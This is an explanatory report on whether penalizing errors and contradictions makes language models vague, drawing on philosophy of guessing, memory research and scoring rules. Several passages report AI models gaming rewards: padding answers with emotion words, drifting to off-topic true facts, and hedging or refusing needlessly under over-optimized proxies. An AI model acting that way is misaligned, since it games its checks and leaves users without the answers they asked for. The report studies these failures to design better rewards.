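# Whether penalizing contradictions and errors makes language models vague, hedged and uninformative

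## How a penalty for errors or contradictions can favor saying less

A language model generates text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Some of that text is false but reads as smoothly as the rest, and developers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. To reduce them, developers use scores that go down when a model states something false or unsupported (a hallucination penalty) or when two of its statements conflict (a contradiction penalty).

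A model can reduce its errors and contradictions by getting more things right or by committing itself to less. If it answers "the 1940s" instead of "1947", it will make fewer mistakes about dates without learning any new dates. Strategic vagueness is vagueness that appears because it scores better, whether or not the model has any intentions. In the extreme case, a model whose only output is "I don't know" never makes an error, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

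### Training by reward

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to match the text in its training data. A model that only said "I don't know" would do badly at this, because very little of that text consists of those words. The pressure to say less has to come later, when developers score whole responses and adjust the model toward the ones that score well.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains this kind of training with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. It earns a point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and over many rounds it makes the choices that lead to points more often. It learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold without anyone programming that rule. For a language model, the choice is a complete response to a prompt,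 and the points are a score for that response.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model trained to follow users' questions. They collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert calls this score a proxy because it stands in for what users want and only correlates with it. A hallucination penalty is also a proxy, since users want accurate information they can use and the penalty measures only its accuracy.

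Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. It can make a model say more or less, depending on which faults the score fails to penalize. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions a person shows. Surplus synonyms didn't lower its score, and every extra word raised the chance of including the right answer, so the model produced long strings of emotion words until its developers added a penalty for length. Lambert's examples of optimizing a proxy too hard include verbose, confident-sounding responses as well as hedging and needless refusals.

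### Contradicting a source, oneself or the facts

"Hallucination" covers several different failures, and *Drowzee* (2024), a method for testing models for false answers, separates them by what the output conflicts with. A model contradicts its source when it summarizes an article and gets a name wrong. It contradicts itself when it confuses two people it had distinguished earlier in a long answer. It contradicts the facts when its output conflicts with established knowledge. Because people use the term so loosely, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that anyone alleging a hallucination should first name the reference they are checking against.

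Checking for self-contradiction requires only the model's own sentences, while checking facts requires outside evidence. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) builds a detector on the fact that when two sentences contradict each other, at least one must be false. In 63.1% of the contradictions found in ChatGPT's output, both were false. But two sentences that agree can also both be false, or they can agree because neither has any content. A contradiction penalty alone doesn't check sentences against outside evidence, so a model can avoid it entirely by repeating one empty sentence.

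### The arithmetic of adding claims

The basic argument rests on the rule that a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts. "She died in 1934 in France" cannot be more likely than "she died in 1934", because whenever the longer statement is true, the shorter one is too. Each added claim therefore raises the risk of error or leaves it unchanged. A statement like "she died at some point or is still alive" rules nothing out, so no checker will ever mark it as false. Philosophers of science have long studied this tradeoff between how informative a statement is and how probable it is.

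Suppose each claim a model makes is 95% likely to be true, and an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The chance that 5 claims are all true is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77%. For 50 claims, it is 7.7%. The number of pairs of claims that could contradict each other grows faster than the number of claims. Among *n* claims there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 claims form 10 pairs and 50 claims form 1,225.

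How strongly a penalty favors the shorter answer depends on how it counts errors. If one false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong, the longer answer is ten times less likely to pass. Kalai and colleagues fit long answers into their framework this way, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural. If each false claim is penalized separately, the longer answer's expected penalty is ten times higher, because it contains 2.5 false claims on average and the shorter one contains 0.25. If the score is factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, the expected score is 95% for both answers, so on these assumptions it gives no reason to prefer the shorter one.

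The reason, which the example leaves out, is that some claims are riskier than others and a model can state its safest ones first. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. Precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500, mainly because the model ran out of reliable facts, they concluded. When they asked for 400 words on one part of a person's life, precision was two to three points lower than when the model could split the same length between two parts. A model can therefore gain about four points of precision by writing a fifth as much, which is a real incentive to say less, but a much weaker one than in the all-or-nothing case.

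Assuming independence also ignores how errors cluster. If a model's mistakes tend to occur together, the chance that all 5 claims are true could be as high as 95%, and if they tend to occur separately, it could be as low as 75%. For 50 claims, the range is zero to 95%. In the GPT-4o biographies, Zhao and colleagues found a weak correlation, about 0.1, between errors in consecutive claims and almost none between errors further apart. When they planted a false statement in the opening sentence, the later sentences were no less accurate. Independence therefore seems a tolerable approximation, at least for biographies.

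The 1,225 pairs of claims are an upper limit on the number of contradictions, and the actual number may be far smaller. Most of the pairs could never conflict because they concern unrelated facts, such as a birthplace and a prize. Claims that follow from the same mistaken belief will also usually be consistent with each other.

### Five ways of saying less

Take a question in three parts: when, where and of what did Marie Curie die?

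| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Full answer | She died on July 4, 1934, at a sanatorium in Passy, France, of aplastic anemia. |
| Abstaining | I don't know. |
| Hedging | She may have died on July 4, 1934, possibly at a sanatorium in Passy, and some sources suggest aplastic anemia. |
| Coarsening | She died in the 1930s, in Europe, of an illness. |
| Omitting | She died on July 4, 1934. |
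| Drifting | She won Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry. |

Abstaining is the easiest of these to see and count. Hedging keeps all the details but states them less firmly, so whether it escapes a penalty depends on the checker. A checker that removes "possibly" before looking up the claim will treat the hedged answer the same as the unhedged one.

Coarsening answers every part of the question, but less specifically, and it is often the right thing to do. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers try to be as informative as the conversation requires and to avoid claims they lack evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that these aims can conflict, and the speaker then has to give up some of one or the other. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different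 wrong dates in three attempts. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true and more useful than any of those dates.

Omission is harder to notice, because the remaining text may be specific and correct. Mündler and colleagues show how removing contradictions can cause it. ChatGPT had described the PlayStation 4 as both the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles and the fourth. Their system resolved the conflict by deleting both claims and keeping only the release date, 2013, even though "fourth" was correct.

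A model drifts when it replaces what the user asked for with content that is easier to get right. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe seeing this while training a model to be more factual. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers also imagine a model that would score highly on a count of true claims by answering every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

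None of these answers is suspicious on its own. A model should abstain if it has no reliable information about Curie's death, and give the decade if that is all it has. Calling an answer strategically vague requires evidence that the model could have given a better one and that the scoring rewarded the worse one.

### What the prediction needs

That saying less is safer does not yet mean that a trained model will do it. The prediction needs three conditions to hold together:

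1. A vague answer is available, and it scores well.
2. Nothing else in the reward pays for content.
3. Training finds that answer.

Ordinary tests often don't meet the first condition. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company post accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model ranks two points higher on accuracy, which scores abstentions and mistakes equally at zero, even though its error rate is 49 points higher. Training on accuracy alone rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, so it gives a model no incentive to become vague.

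A reward can also encourage content unintentionally. Chen and colleagues report that optimizing for factuality alone can lead to shorter, less detailed answers, yet when they trained a model on their precision term by itself, the average number of supported facts per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0. One possible explanation is that, to avoid dividing by zero, they divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. A single correct claim then scores 1/2, five score 5/6, and fifty score 50/51, so the term rewards adding at least the first few facts. They did not test whether this caused the rise. However, a judge model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, and Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the added facts were less relevant to the question.

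The third condition is that vague responses must turn up during training, because reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model already produces at least occasionally. Chen and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt and pushed the model toward those that beat the group's average, so a prompt gave no training signal about vagueness if none of its four responses was vague. Developers also commonly add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which Lambert describes as the usual guard against over-optimization. A model that starts out specific may therefore stay specific for some time, even under a score that would favor silence. A model that already hedges and declines now and then would need to change much less to become vague.

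The rest of this report examines these conditions, starting with the value of a specific answer, because a designer who wants to reward content must decide that first.

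## Deciding what a specific answer is worth

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that science must aim at more than avoiding error, because an empty statement can never be false. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he compared the forecast "it will rain on Friday" with "it will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday". The longer forecast rules out more possible outcomes, so in Popper's terms it has more content, but it is also less likely to come true. Because probability falls as content rises, a scientist who wanted only probable theories would end up preferring empty ones.

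Popper was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who had proposed in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) to judge a hypothesis by its probability given the evidence. Carnap later answered that "confirmation" can mean either how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence or how much the evidence has raised its probability. Bayesians, who treat learning as updating probabilities, have built on that reply. They say we want a bold theory that the evidence makes probable. Suppose a theory starts with a 10% chance of being true and predicts a test result that would otherwise have a 5% chance of occurring. If the result occurs, the theory's probability rises to 69%, whereas no test can raise the probability of a theory that fits every possible result.

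So narrow claims can become probable, but only with evidence. A model that has learned the day Marie Curie died can state it with little risk of error. When the model is unsure and has nothing further to consult, Popper's tradeoff applies again, and any narrower answer is less likely to be true. A designer who still wants specific answers has to decide how much they are worth.

### Measuring how much an answer says

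In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), Carnap and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave content a number. The content of a statement is 1 minus its probability. (They meant a logical probability, fixed before any evidence comes in, but the formula works the same way with ordinary degrees of belief.)

An example from *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) illustrates the measure. Latif has offers from four law schools, and nobody knows his preferences. Of recent applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" has a content of 0.62 and "Yale or Harvard" 0.32, while "one of those four" has none. "He will go to Yale and he won't" has a probability of zero, so its content is 1, the highest possible.

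Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this odd result, on the grounds that a contradiction is too informative to be true. A reward based on content alone would be highest for contradictions, so it would need a contradiction penalty. But that penalty would not discourage an answer with very little content, such as "He will go somewhere", which contradicts nothing.

Giving credit for content only when the statement is true is an obvious fix, but it favors strange guesses. The expected credit is the statement's probability times 1 minus that probability, which is highest at 50%. For Latif, the highest-scoring guesses would be "Yale or NYU" and "Harvard or Stanford", each of which leaves out a school that is more likely than one it includes. This measure counts a claim as more informative just because it is improbable. A correct "NYU" gets more credit than a correct "Yale", although each names exactly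 one school.

### Levi's boldness parameter

The philosopher Isaac Levi avoided this in *Gambling with Truth* (1967) by counting possible answers instead of weighing their probabilities. As Dorst and Mandelkern restate his rule, the expected value of an answer is

*P* − *q* × *k*/*n*

where *P* is the answer's probability, *n* is the number of possible answers to the question, and *k* is the number that the answer leaves open. The parameter *q*, between 0 and 1, is the speaker's boldness. A bolder speaker pays more for each possibility left open.

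With four schools, Levi's rule keeps a school in the answer only if its probability is higher than *q*/4. When *q* is below 0.48, all four schools stay in. Between 0.48 and 0.80 NYU drops out, and above 0.80 Stanford drops out too. Harvard always stays in, because its probability is 30% and *q*/4 can't exceed 25%. Even the boldest speaker following the rule would therefore say "Yale or Harvard", though many people would just guess "Yale".

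Contradictions cause a different problem. A contradiction has no chance of being true and rules out every possible answer, so it always scores zero, but an ordinary answer can score below zero. If the question is "Will Latif go to Yale?", "yes" scores 0.38 − *q*/2, which is negative when *q* is above 0.76. Dorst and Mandelkern object that "he will and he won't" would then rank above "yes".

A contradiction would never rank first, since "no" is always worth at least 0.12. That might be enough for a person choosing the best answer, but reinforcement learning also depends on how the worse answers compare. Chen and colleagues' method makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's average. If a group contained only contradictions and wrong guesses, scoring by Levi's rule would make the contradictions more likely.

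### A price for narrowness

Dorst and Mandelkern propose multiplying instead of subtracting. The expected value of an answer is

*P* × *J*^*S*

where *S* is the share of the possible answers that it excludes. "Yale" excludes three schools out of four, so *S* is 0.75. *J* is a number no smaller than 1 that represents how much the guesser values being informative. (The letter is for William James, who wrote about the conflict between believing truths and avoiding errors.) A false answer is worth nothing however narrow it is, and a true one is worth *J*^*S*. A contradiction is never true, so it always scores zero, below any answer that has a chance of being right.

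Here are the values for the four sensible guesses about Latif.

| Guess | Probability | *J* = 1 | *J* = 2 | *J* = 5 | *J* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 2.45 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of those four | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When *J* is 1, every true answer is worth the same, so the least informative answer scores best because it is the most likely to be true. A designer creates this situation by penalizing falsehoods without rewarding content.

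As *J* rises, the best guess narrows one school at a time. Dropping NYU lowers the probability of being right from 100% to 88% but multiplies the value of a true answer by *J*^0.25, so it is worthwhile once *J* exceeds (1/0.88)^4, or 1.67. By the same calculation, dropping Stanford becomes worthwhile once *J* passes 2.80, and dropping Harvard once it passes 10.25. Dropping Harvard requires a much larger *J* because it lowers the probability by 30 percentage points. The guesser's beliefs about Latif are the same in every column. Training could therefore change a model's answer from "Yale" to "one of those four" without changing the model's knowledge, if the reward gave narrow answers little enough extra value.

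The formula also rules out several kinds of bad answer, whatever *J* is. "Not Yale" is more probable than "Yale", at 62%, but it excludes only one school, and "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" also excludes one school, with a probability of 88%. Adding "and it's cold in London today" to a guess excludes no further schools and could make the guess false. The model that drifted into immigration law when asked who Leon Wildes was would score no higher for facts about the law than for "I don't know", because those facts exclude no possibilities about the man.

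Dorst and Mandelkern meant the formula to describe a rational state of mind, and they deliberately left practical stakes out. If someone threatens to punch you unless you name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you should name a number, but Dorst and Mandelkern would not count it as your best guess in their sense. When *J* is instead used as part of a reward, it stands for what the asker wants, so it should include the stakes.

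### Does the number of possible answers matter?

The philosopher Mattias Skipper makes the most detailed criticism in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*. He accepts the tradeoff and the multiplication but rejects the measure of how specific a guess is.

In his first example, the formula at *J* = 4 looks risk-neutral for a coin but not for a die. For the coin, "heads" and "heads or tails" are worth the same. Someone who is neutral about the coin should presumably be neutral about a fair die too, since neither gives any reason to favor one outcome over another. But for the die, a single number is worth 0.53, "one of the six" is worth 1, and any set of four numbers is worth more than either.

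Skipper also considers a golf tournament in which Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning and Phil Mickelson 1%. If the only other option is "someone else", "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson" as long as *J* is above 1.03. If the other players are listed separately and split the remaining 1%, each player is a smaller share of the possible answers, so leaving Mickelson out adds less to the guess's value. At *J* = 5, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes the better guess once the field reaches 159 players. Skipper finds it hard to see why the number of players with almost no chance should matter. He proposes that a comparison between two guesses should depend only on their probabilities and on how many answers each leaves open.

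To get this, he measures specificity as the logarithm of *n*/*k*, where *n* is the number of possible answers and *k* is the number left open. The number of golfers then cancels out of every comparison. With natural logarithms, all guesses about a fair coin or a fair die are equally good at *J* = *e*, about 2.72. Latif's case works much as before, but the best guess now narrows at *J* = 1.56, 1.89 and 2.32.

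The difference is much larger for dates and quantities. Suppose a model is asked in which year of the twentieth century something happened, and is 90% sure it was in the 1940s and 45% sure it was in 1947. On Dorst and Mandelkern's measure, the decade excludes 90 of the 100 possible years and the exact year excludes 99. That small gain justifies halving the probability only if *J* is above about 2,200. On Skipper's measure, "1947" scores higher than "the 1940s" once *J* passes 1.35. A designer who set *J* at 5 or 10 after looking at examples like Latif's, and then applied the original formula to dates, would train a model to give decades instead of years.

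Skipper's version also has a drawback. In a race where Ajax has a 50% chance, Benji 26% and Cody 24%, no value of *J* makes "Ajax or Benji" the best guess. Under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, it is the best guess when *J* is between 2.28 and 3.51. They agree that people tend to avoid guesses that include one option but leave out another that is almost as likely, but they regard such guesses as odd, not irrational. This difference matters little for training, where either result would do. The choice of measure for dates and quantities matters much more, and the logarithm seems clearly better there.

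Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, use neither *J* nor expected value. They rule out a guess if another is at least as probable and at least as specific, and strictly better on one of the two. The remaining guesses form what economists call a Pareto front. Of the 15 possible combinations of schools for Latif, only the four in the table remain.

Their test is useful because it needs so few assumptions. A designer can use it to reject "Harvard" or "Yale or NYU" without deciding what specificity is worth, but it does not rank the four remaining answers. Moving along the front from the widest guess to the narrowest lowers the probability of being right by 12 points, then 20, then 30. Whether each step is worthwhile depends on some value from outside the theory, such as profit or someone's happiness. A training reward has to rank these answers, so a designer who removes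 *J* from the theory still has to decide what specificity is worth.

Linnemann and Azhar also point out that a guesser can improve by gathering evidence that changes the probabilities. Someone who finds out more about Latif may be able to name a single school with 80% confidence. That guess is as specific as the old "Yale" and more likely to be right, whereas moving along the front only trades specificity for the chance of being right, or the reverse.

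### How people make the trade

Psychologists have studied the same choice in people recalling facts and events. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, give the example of a witness who names three of the five people present at an event. If all three were there, the report is 100% accurate but only 60% complete. If the witness adds a fourth person who wasn't there, accuracy falls to 75% and completeness stays the same. An accuracy score depends only on what witnesses say, so it gives them a reason to leave out anything doubtful.

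In experiments published in 1994, Koriat and Goldsmith required some participants to answer every question and let others skip questions. The option to skip raised accuracy by 61% to 89% when people had to produce the answers themselves, and by 15% to 38% when they picked from a list. The researchers also varied the penalty, so that a wrong answer either lost participants as much as a right answer earned or forfeited all their winnings. Participants facing the harsher penalty were substantially more accurate, and a quarter of them made no errors, but as a group they gave fewer correct answers.

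Later work with a less extreme penalty found the same pattern. When the penalty for an error was ten times the reward for a correct answer, people demanded more confidence before answering, made fewer errors and gave fewer correct answers. People who were good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones could discard mostly errors, while the others also discarded a good deal of correct information.

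Rewards for saying more were far less effective. Koriat and Goldsmith report from earlier research that paying people to recall as many correct items as possible generally doesn't increase the number they recall. Incentives changed what people were willing to report much more easily than what they could remember. A penalty on a model that can't look anything up would probably have a similar effect, since reporting less is the quickest response available to it.

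Those studies offered a choice between answering and staying silent. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied how wide a range people prefer when they can answer with one. In work from 1995, they argued that listeners want estimates that are both reasonably accurate and narrow enough to use. A forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80% is almost sure to be right, but it is too wide to be useful. Yaniv and Foster modeled the informativeness of a range as the logarithm of its width, and this fitted their participants' judgments well. On a logarithmic scale, halving a range adds the same amount of informativeness whether it spans a century or a decade. This is some evidence for Skipper's measure over Dorst and Mandelkern's, at least for numbers.

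Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer tested this choice directly in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2002). They asked students 40 questions with numerical answers, such as when Boris Becker last won Wimbledon. The students first answered each question twice, for example with a 3-year range and a 10-year range. They then chose which answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

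In the first experiment, the narrow answers were right 32% of the time and the wide ones 75%. Someone who cared only about being right would nearly always have chosen the wide answer, yet the 40 students chose the narrow one for 41% of the questions. They chose with some skill, since the narrow answers they gave were right half the time and the ones they held back would have been right only 21% of the time. In two further experiments, students chose the narrow answer 30% and 24% of the time.

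The last of these experiments varied the payment for a correct narrow answer, which was 2 shekels on half of the questions and 5 on the rest. A correct wide answer always earned 1 shekel (about 25 cents), and any wrong answer cost 1 shekel. The higher payment raised the share of narrow answers from 19% to 29%.

That is a weak response. At 5 shekels, a narrow answer earns more on average whenever it is more than a third as likely to be right as the wide one. The students' confidence averaged 35% for narrow answers and 60% for wide ones, so by their own estimates they should have given narrow answers most of the time. Swapping the two pay scales after they had answered would have lowered their average earnings only from 14.6 shekels to 14.0.

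A simple rule, with a confidence threshold fitted to each student, correctly predicted about 90% of the choices: give the narrow answer if you are confident enough in it, and otherwise give the wide one. Goldsmith and colleagues also tested a rule that compares the expected payoffs of the two answers, which is close in spirit to Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, and it predicted only 76%. The students wanted to be informative, but they adjusted only slightly when being informative became worth much more. This suggests that human answers are a poor guide to what specificity is worth, though it doesn't refute Dorst and Mandelkern, who say their model isn't meant to predict what particular people will guess.

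### When the honest answer is uselessly wide

The confidence rule implies that people who know very little, if they insist on being 80% sure, should keep widening their answer until they are, even if they end up saying that a film came out "between 1880 and 1970". People don't do this. In a 1997 study, Yaniv and Foster asked participants for ranges wide enough to be right 95% of the time. The ranges were right 47% of the time and would have had to be 17 times wider to reach the target.

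Overconfidence probably explains part of that gap. In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008), Ackerman and Goldsmith looked for other explanations. They gave 24 students 40 questions, half moderately hard and half very hard. The students answered as if helping a friend, using ranges as wide or narrow as they liked, and then stated how confident they were.

The students were right on 63% of the moderately hard questions and 37% of the very hard ones. They were more overconfident on the very hard ones, but they knew those answers were worse. Their average confidence was 60% on the very hard questions and 71% on the moderately hard ones. They could have closed that gap by giving wider ranges, but chose not to. In a follow-up, some students had already seen the answers to certain questions in what they thought was a separate reading task. Answers to the same questions were then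 more confident and more accurate, so the difference came from how much people knew, not from how the questions were worded.

Ackerman and Goldsmith conclude that people also have a minimum standard of informativeness. When no answer is both specific enough to be worth giving and likely enough to be correct, people tend to accept a higher risk of being wrong. In a further experiment, participants could answer "don't know", and they did so for 45% of the very hard questions and 30% of the moderately hard ones.

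People seem to regard "between 5 and 200" as a worse answer than "I don't know" to the question of how many countries Africa has, because it looks like an answer but is useless as one. The philosophers' formulas don't reflect this preference. The range is certainly true, and it is informative if informativeness means ruling out possibilities, so either version of the formula scores it at least as high as "I don't know". A designer who shares the preference could set a maximum width for each question and give no extra reward for anything wider. Without such a limit, a model could collect small rewards for ranges that no one would want.

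### What the asker wants to know

Before setting *J*, a designer has to decide which question the answer should settle. "Yale, Harvard or NYU" is a poor reply to someone who asks which school Latif will choose, since "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" is just as specific and more probable. But if the asker only wants to know which coast Latif will live on, the first reply is a complete answer with an 80% chance of being true, because Stanford is the only school in the west. Scoring the reply by how many schools it excludes would penalize it for lacking detail that the asker didn't need.

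Once the question is fixed, we can set *J* by comparing possible answers, which is easier than judging *J* directly. If the asker is indifferent between a single school that is right 38% of the time and a pair of schools that is right 68% of the time, then *J* is 10.25 on Dorst and Mandelkern's formula. Someone about to rent an apartment for Latif may need one city and accept the risk, while a friend wondering whether Latif will be within driving distance would probably take the pair.

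Asking the model for all four percentages would avoid the choice, and probability scores such as the Brier score can grade those percentages. But many users want a sentence, which has to stop at some level of detail. If the designer uses one value of *J* for every question, that level will be wrong for some users. For example, a friend deciding when to visit may only need to know that a birthday is "sometime in autumn", but someone filling in a passport form needs the exact date.

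## Choosing a scoring rule for short answers

As the SimpleQA comparison showed, right-or-wrong grading gives no more credit for "I don't know" than for a mistake. Any guess that might be right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", even a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their earlier paper). Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 out of 10 because it is unhelpful, while a fair response containing hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

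They also reran the comparison between o4-mini and a newer, more cautious model, this time GPT-5-mini. On the SimpleQA questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of them. o4-mini had looked more accurate only because it guessed more. When the prompt told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

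### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when

*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

| Penalty λ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 95% sure |
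|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | 0.50 |

The rule is much older than language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should reject an input instead of risking an error. The rule has several equivalent forms. Kalai and colleagues mostly use one that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and λ/(1 + λ) for abstaining, because they find it easier to understand. If abstaining earns 0.75, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

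No single penalty suits every question, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

They tried this on four models from late 2025 or earlier: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under right-or-wrong grading with no stated rule, the safeguard lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points out of 100. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every score by 3 to 12 points. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore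 drop a safeguard that improves the penalized score.

The penalty reversed that decision even when the prompt didn't mention it, but mentioning it helped the models without the safeguard. Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt described the penalty, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign of strong overconfidence. It also means that a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten all four models. This can happen even at a penalty of 1. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites a 2025 index with that penalty on which only 3 of 36 models scored above zero. Testing each model at several penalties, including zero, partly deals with the problem, because at a penalty of zero any model that gets an answer right outscores the program.

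### The year, the decade or the century

The threshold determines whether the model should answer, but not how specific its answer should be. Suppose a user asks when someone was born, and the model has a 40% chance of being right about the year, 80% about the decade and 99% about the century. If the grader accepts only the exact year and λ is 3, the model should abstain. The user then learns nothing, even though the model could have given the decade with 80% confidence.

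If the grader gives full credit for any true answer, naming the century has the highest expected score, 0.99 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.96, compared with 0.2 for the decade and −1.4 for the year.

The obvious remedy is to give less credit for less specific answers, say 1 for the year, 0.5 for the decade and 0.1 for the century. These credits play a similar role to *J* in Dorst and Mandelkern's formula. Whether they work depends on the penalty for errors.

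| Answer | Chance of being right | Full credit, λ = 3 | Graded credit, λ = 0.5 | Graded credit, λ = 3 | Graded credit and penalty, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 40% | −1.4 | 0.1 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Decade | 80% | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Century | 99% | 0.96 | 0.094 | 0.069 | 0.096 |

With a penalty of 0.5, naming the decade scores best. With a penalty of 3, naming the century scores best again, even though a correct century is worth only a tenth of a point. The best answer switches from the decade to the century at a penalty of about 1.58.

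This happens because lower credit makes the same risk less worthwhile. An answer that earns *v* points when right is worth giving only if its probability exceeds λ/(*v* + λ). At λ = 3, the threshold is 75% for the year, 86% for the decade and 97% for the century. The century's probability exceeds its threshold, but the decade's falls six percentage points short. A designer who based the credits on usefulness and the penalty on harm could easily end up rewarding the vaguest answer.

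One fix is to scale the penalty down with the credit, so that a wrong decade loses 1.5 points and a wrong century loses 0.3. Every level of detail then has the same 75% threshold. The decade scores highest, as the last column shows, though only by 0.100 to 0.096. But placing someone in the wrong century is usually a worse mistake than getting the year wrong, and this rule penalizes it much less.

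Neither of the main proposals for three-way scoring specifies how to score partial answers. Kalai and colleagues describe their division into correct, incorrect and abstained as deliberately simple. Ravikumar restricts a similar scheme to questions with discrete answers and leaves partial answers as an open problem.

### Asking for a probability

A designer can also have the model give a probability that its answer is right, and then grade that probability. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, still works for this. If the probability is *q*, the score is (*q* − 1)² when the answer is right and *q*² when it is wrong, and lower is better.

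Suppose the model's real degree of belief is *p*. The score it should expect is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term doesn't depend on the model's report, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so any other report makes the expected score worse. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

Under many natural-looking scores, reporting an honest probability isn't a forecaster's best strategy. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who thought rain was 70% likely would expect to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by saying 100%. Forecasters call this "hedging", which Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein defined in 1967 as reporting a probability that differs from one's actual judgment. Hedging in this sense can make a forecast sound more certain, as it does here, whereas adding "possibly" to a sentence always makes it sound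 less certain. Under the Brier score, the same forecaster expects to lose 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

A Brier score alone, however, doesn't reward the model for being right. If the model reports its true confidence *p*, its expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the answer is certain to be wrong, so a model could score perfectly by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score. An honest report then earns *p*² on average, so the model does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating its true confidence.

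This score is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a penalty rule in which a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ and abstaining earns 0, where τ is the threshold. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence *q* is above τ, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is (1 − (1 − *q*)²)/2 for a right answer and −*q*²/2 for a wrong one. This is half the score in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that proper scores for yes-or-no events are in general weighted averages of threshold scores like these. Asking for a probability therefore amounts to testing the model at every penalty at once, so the designer doesn't have to pick one.

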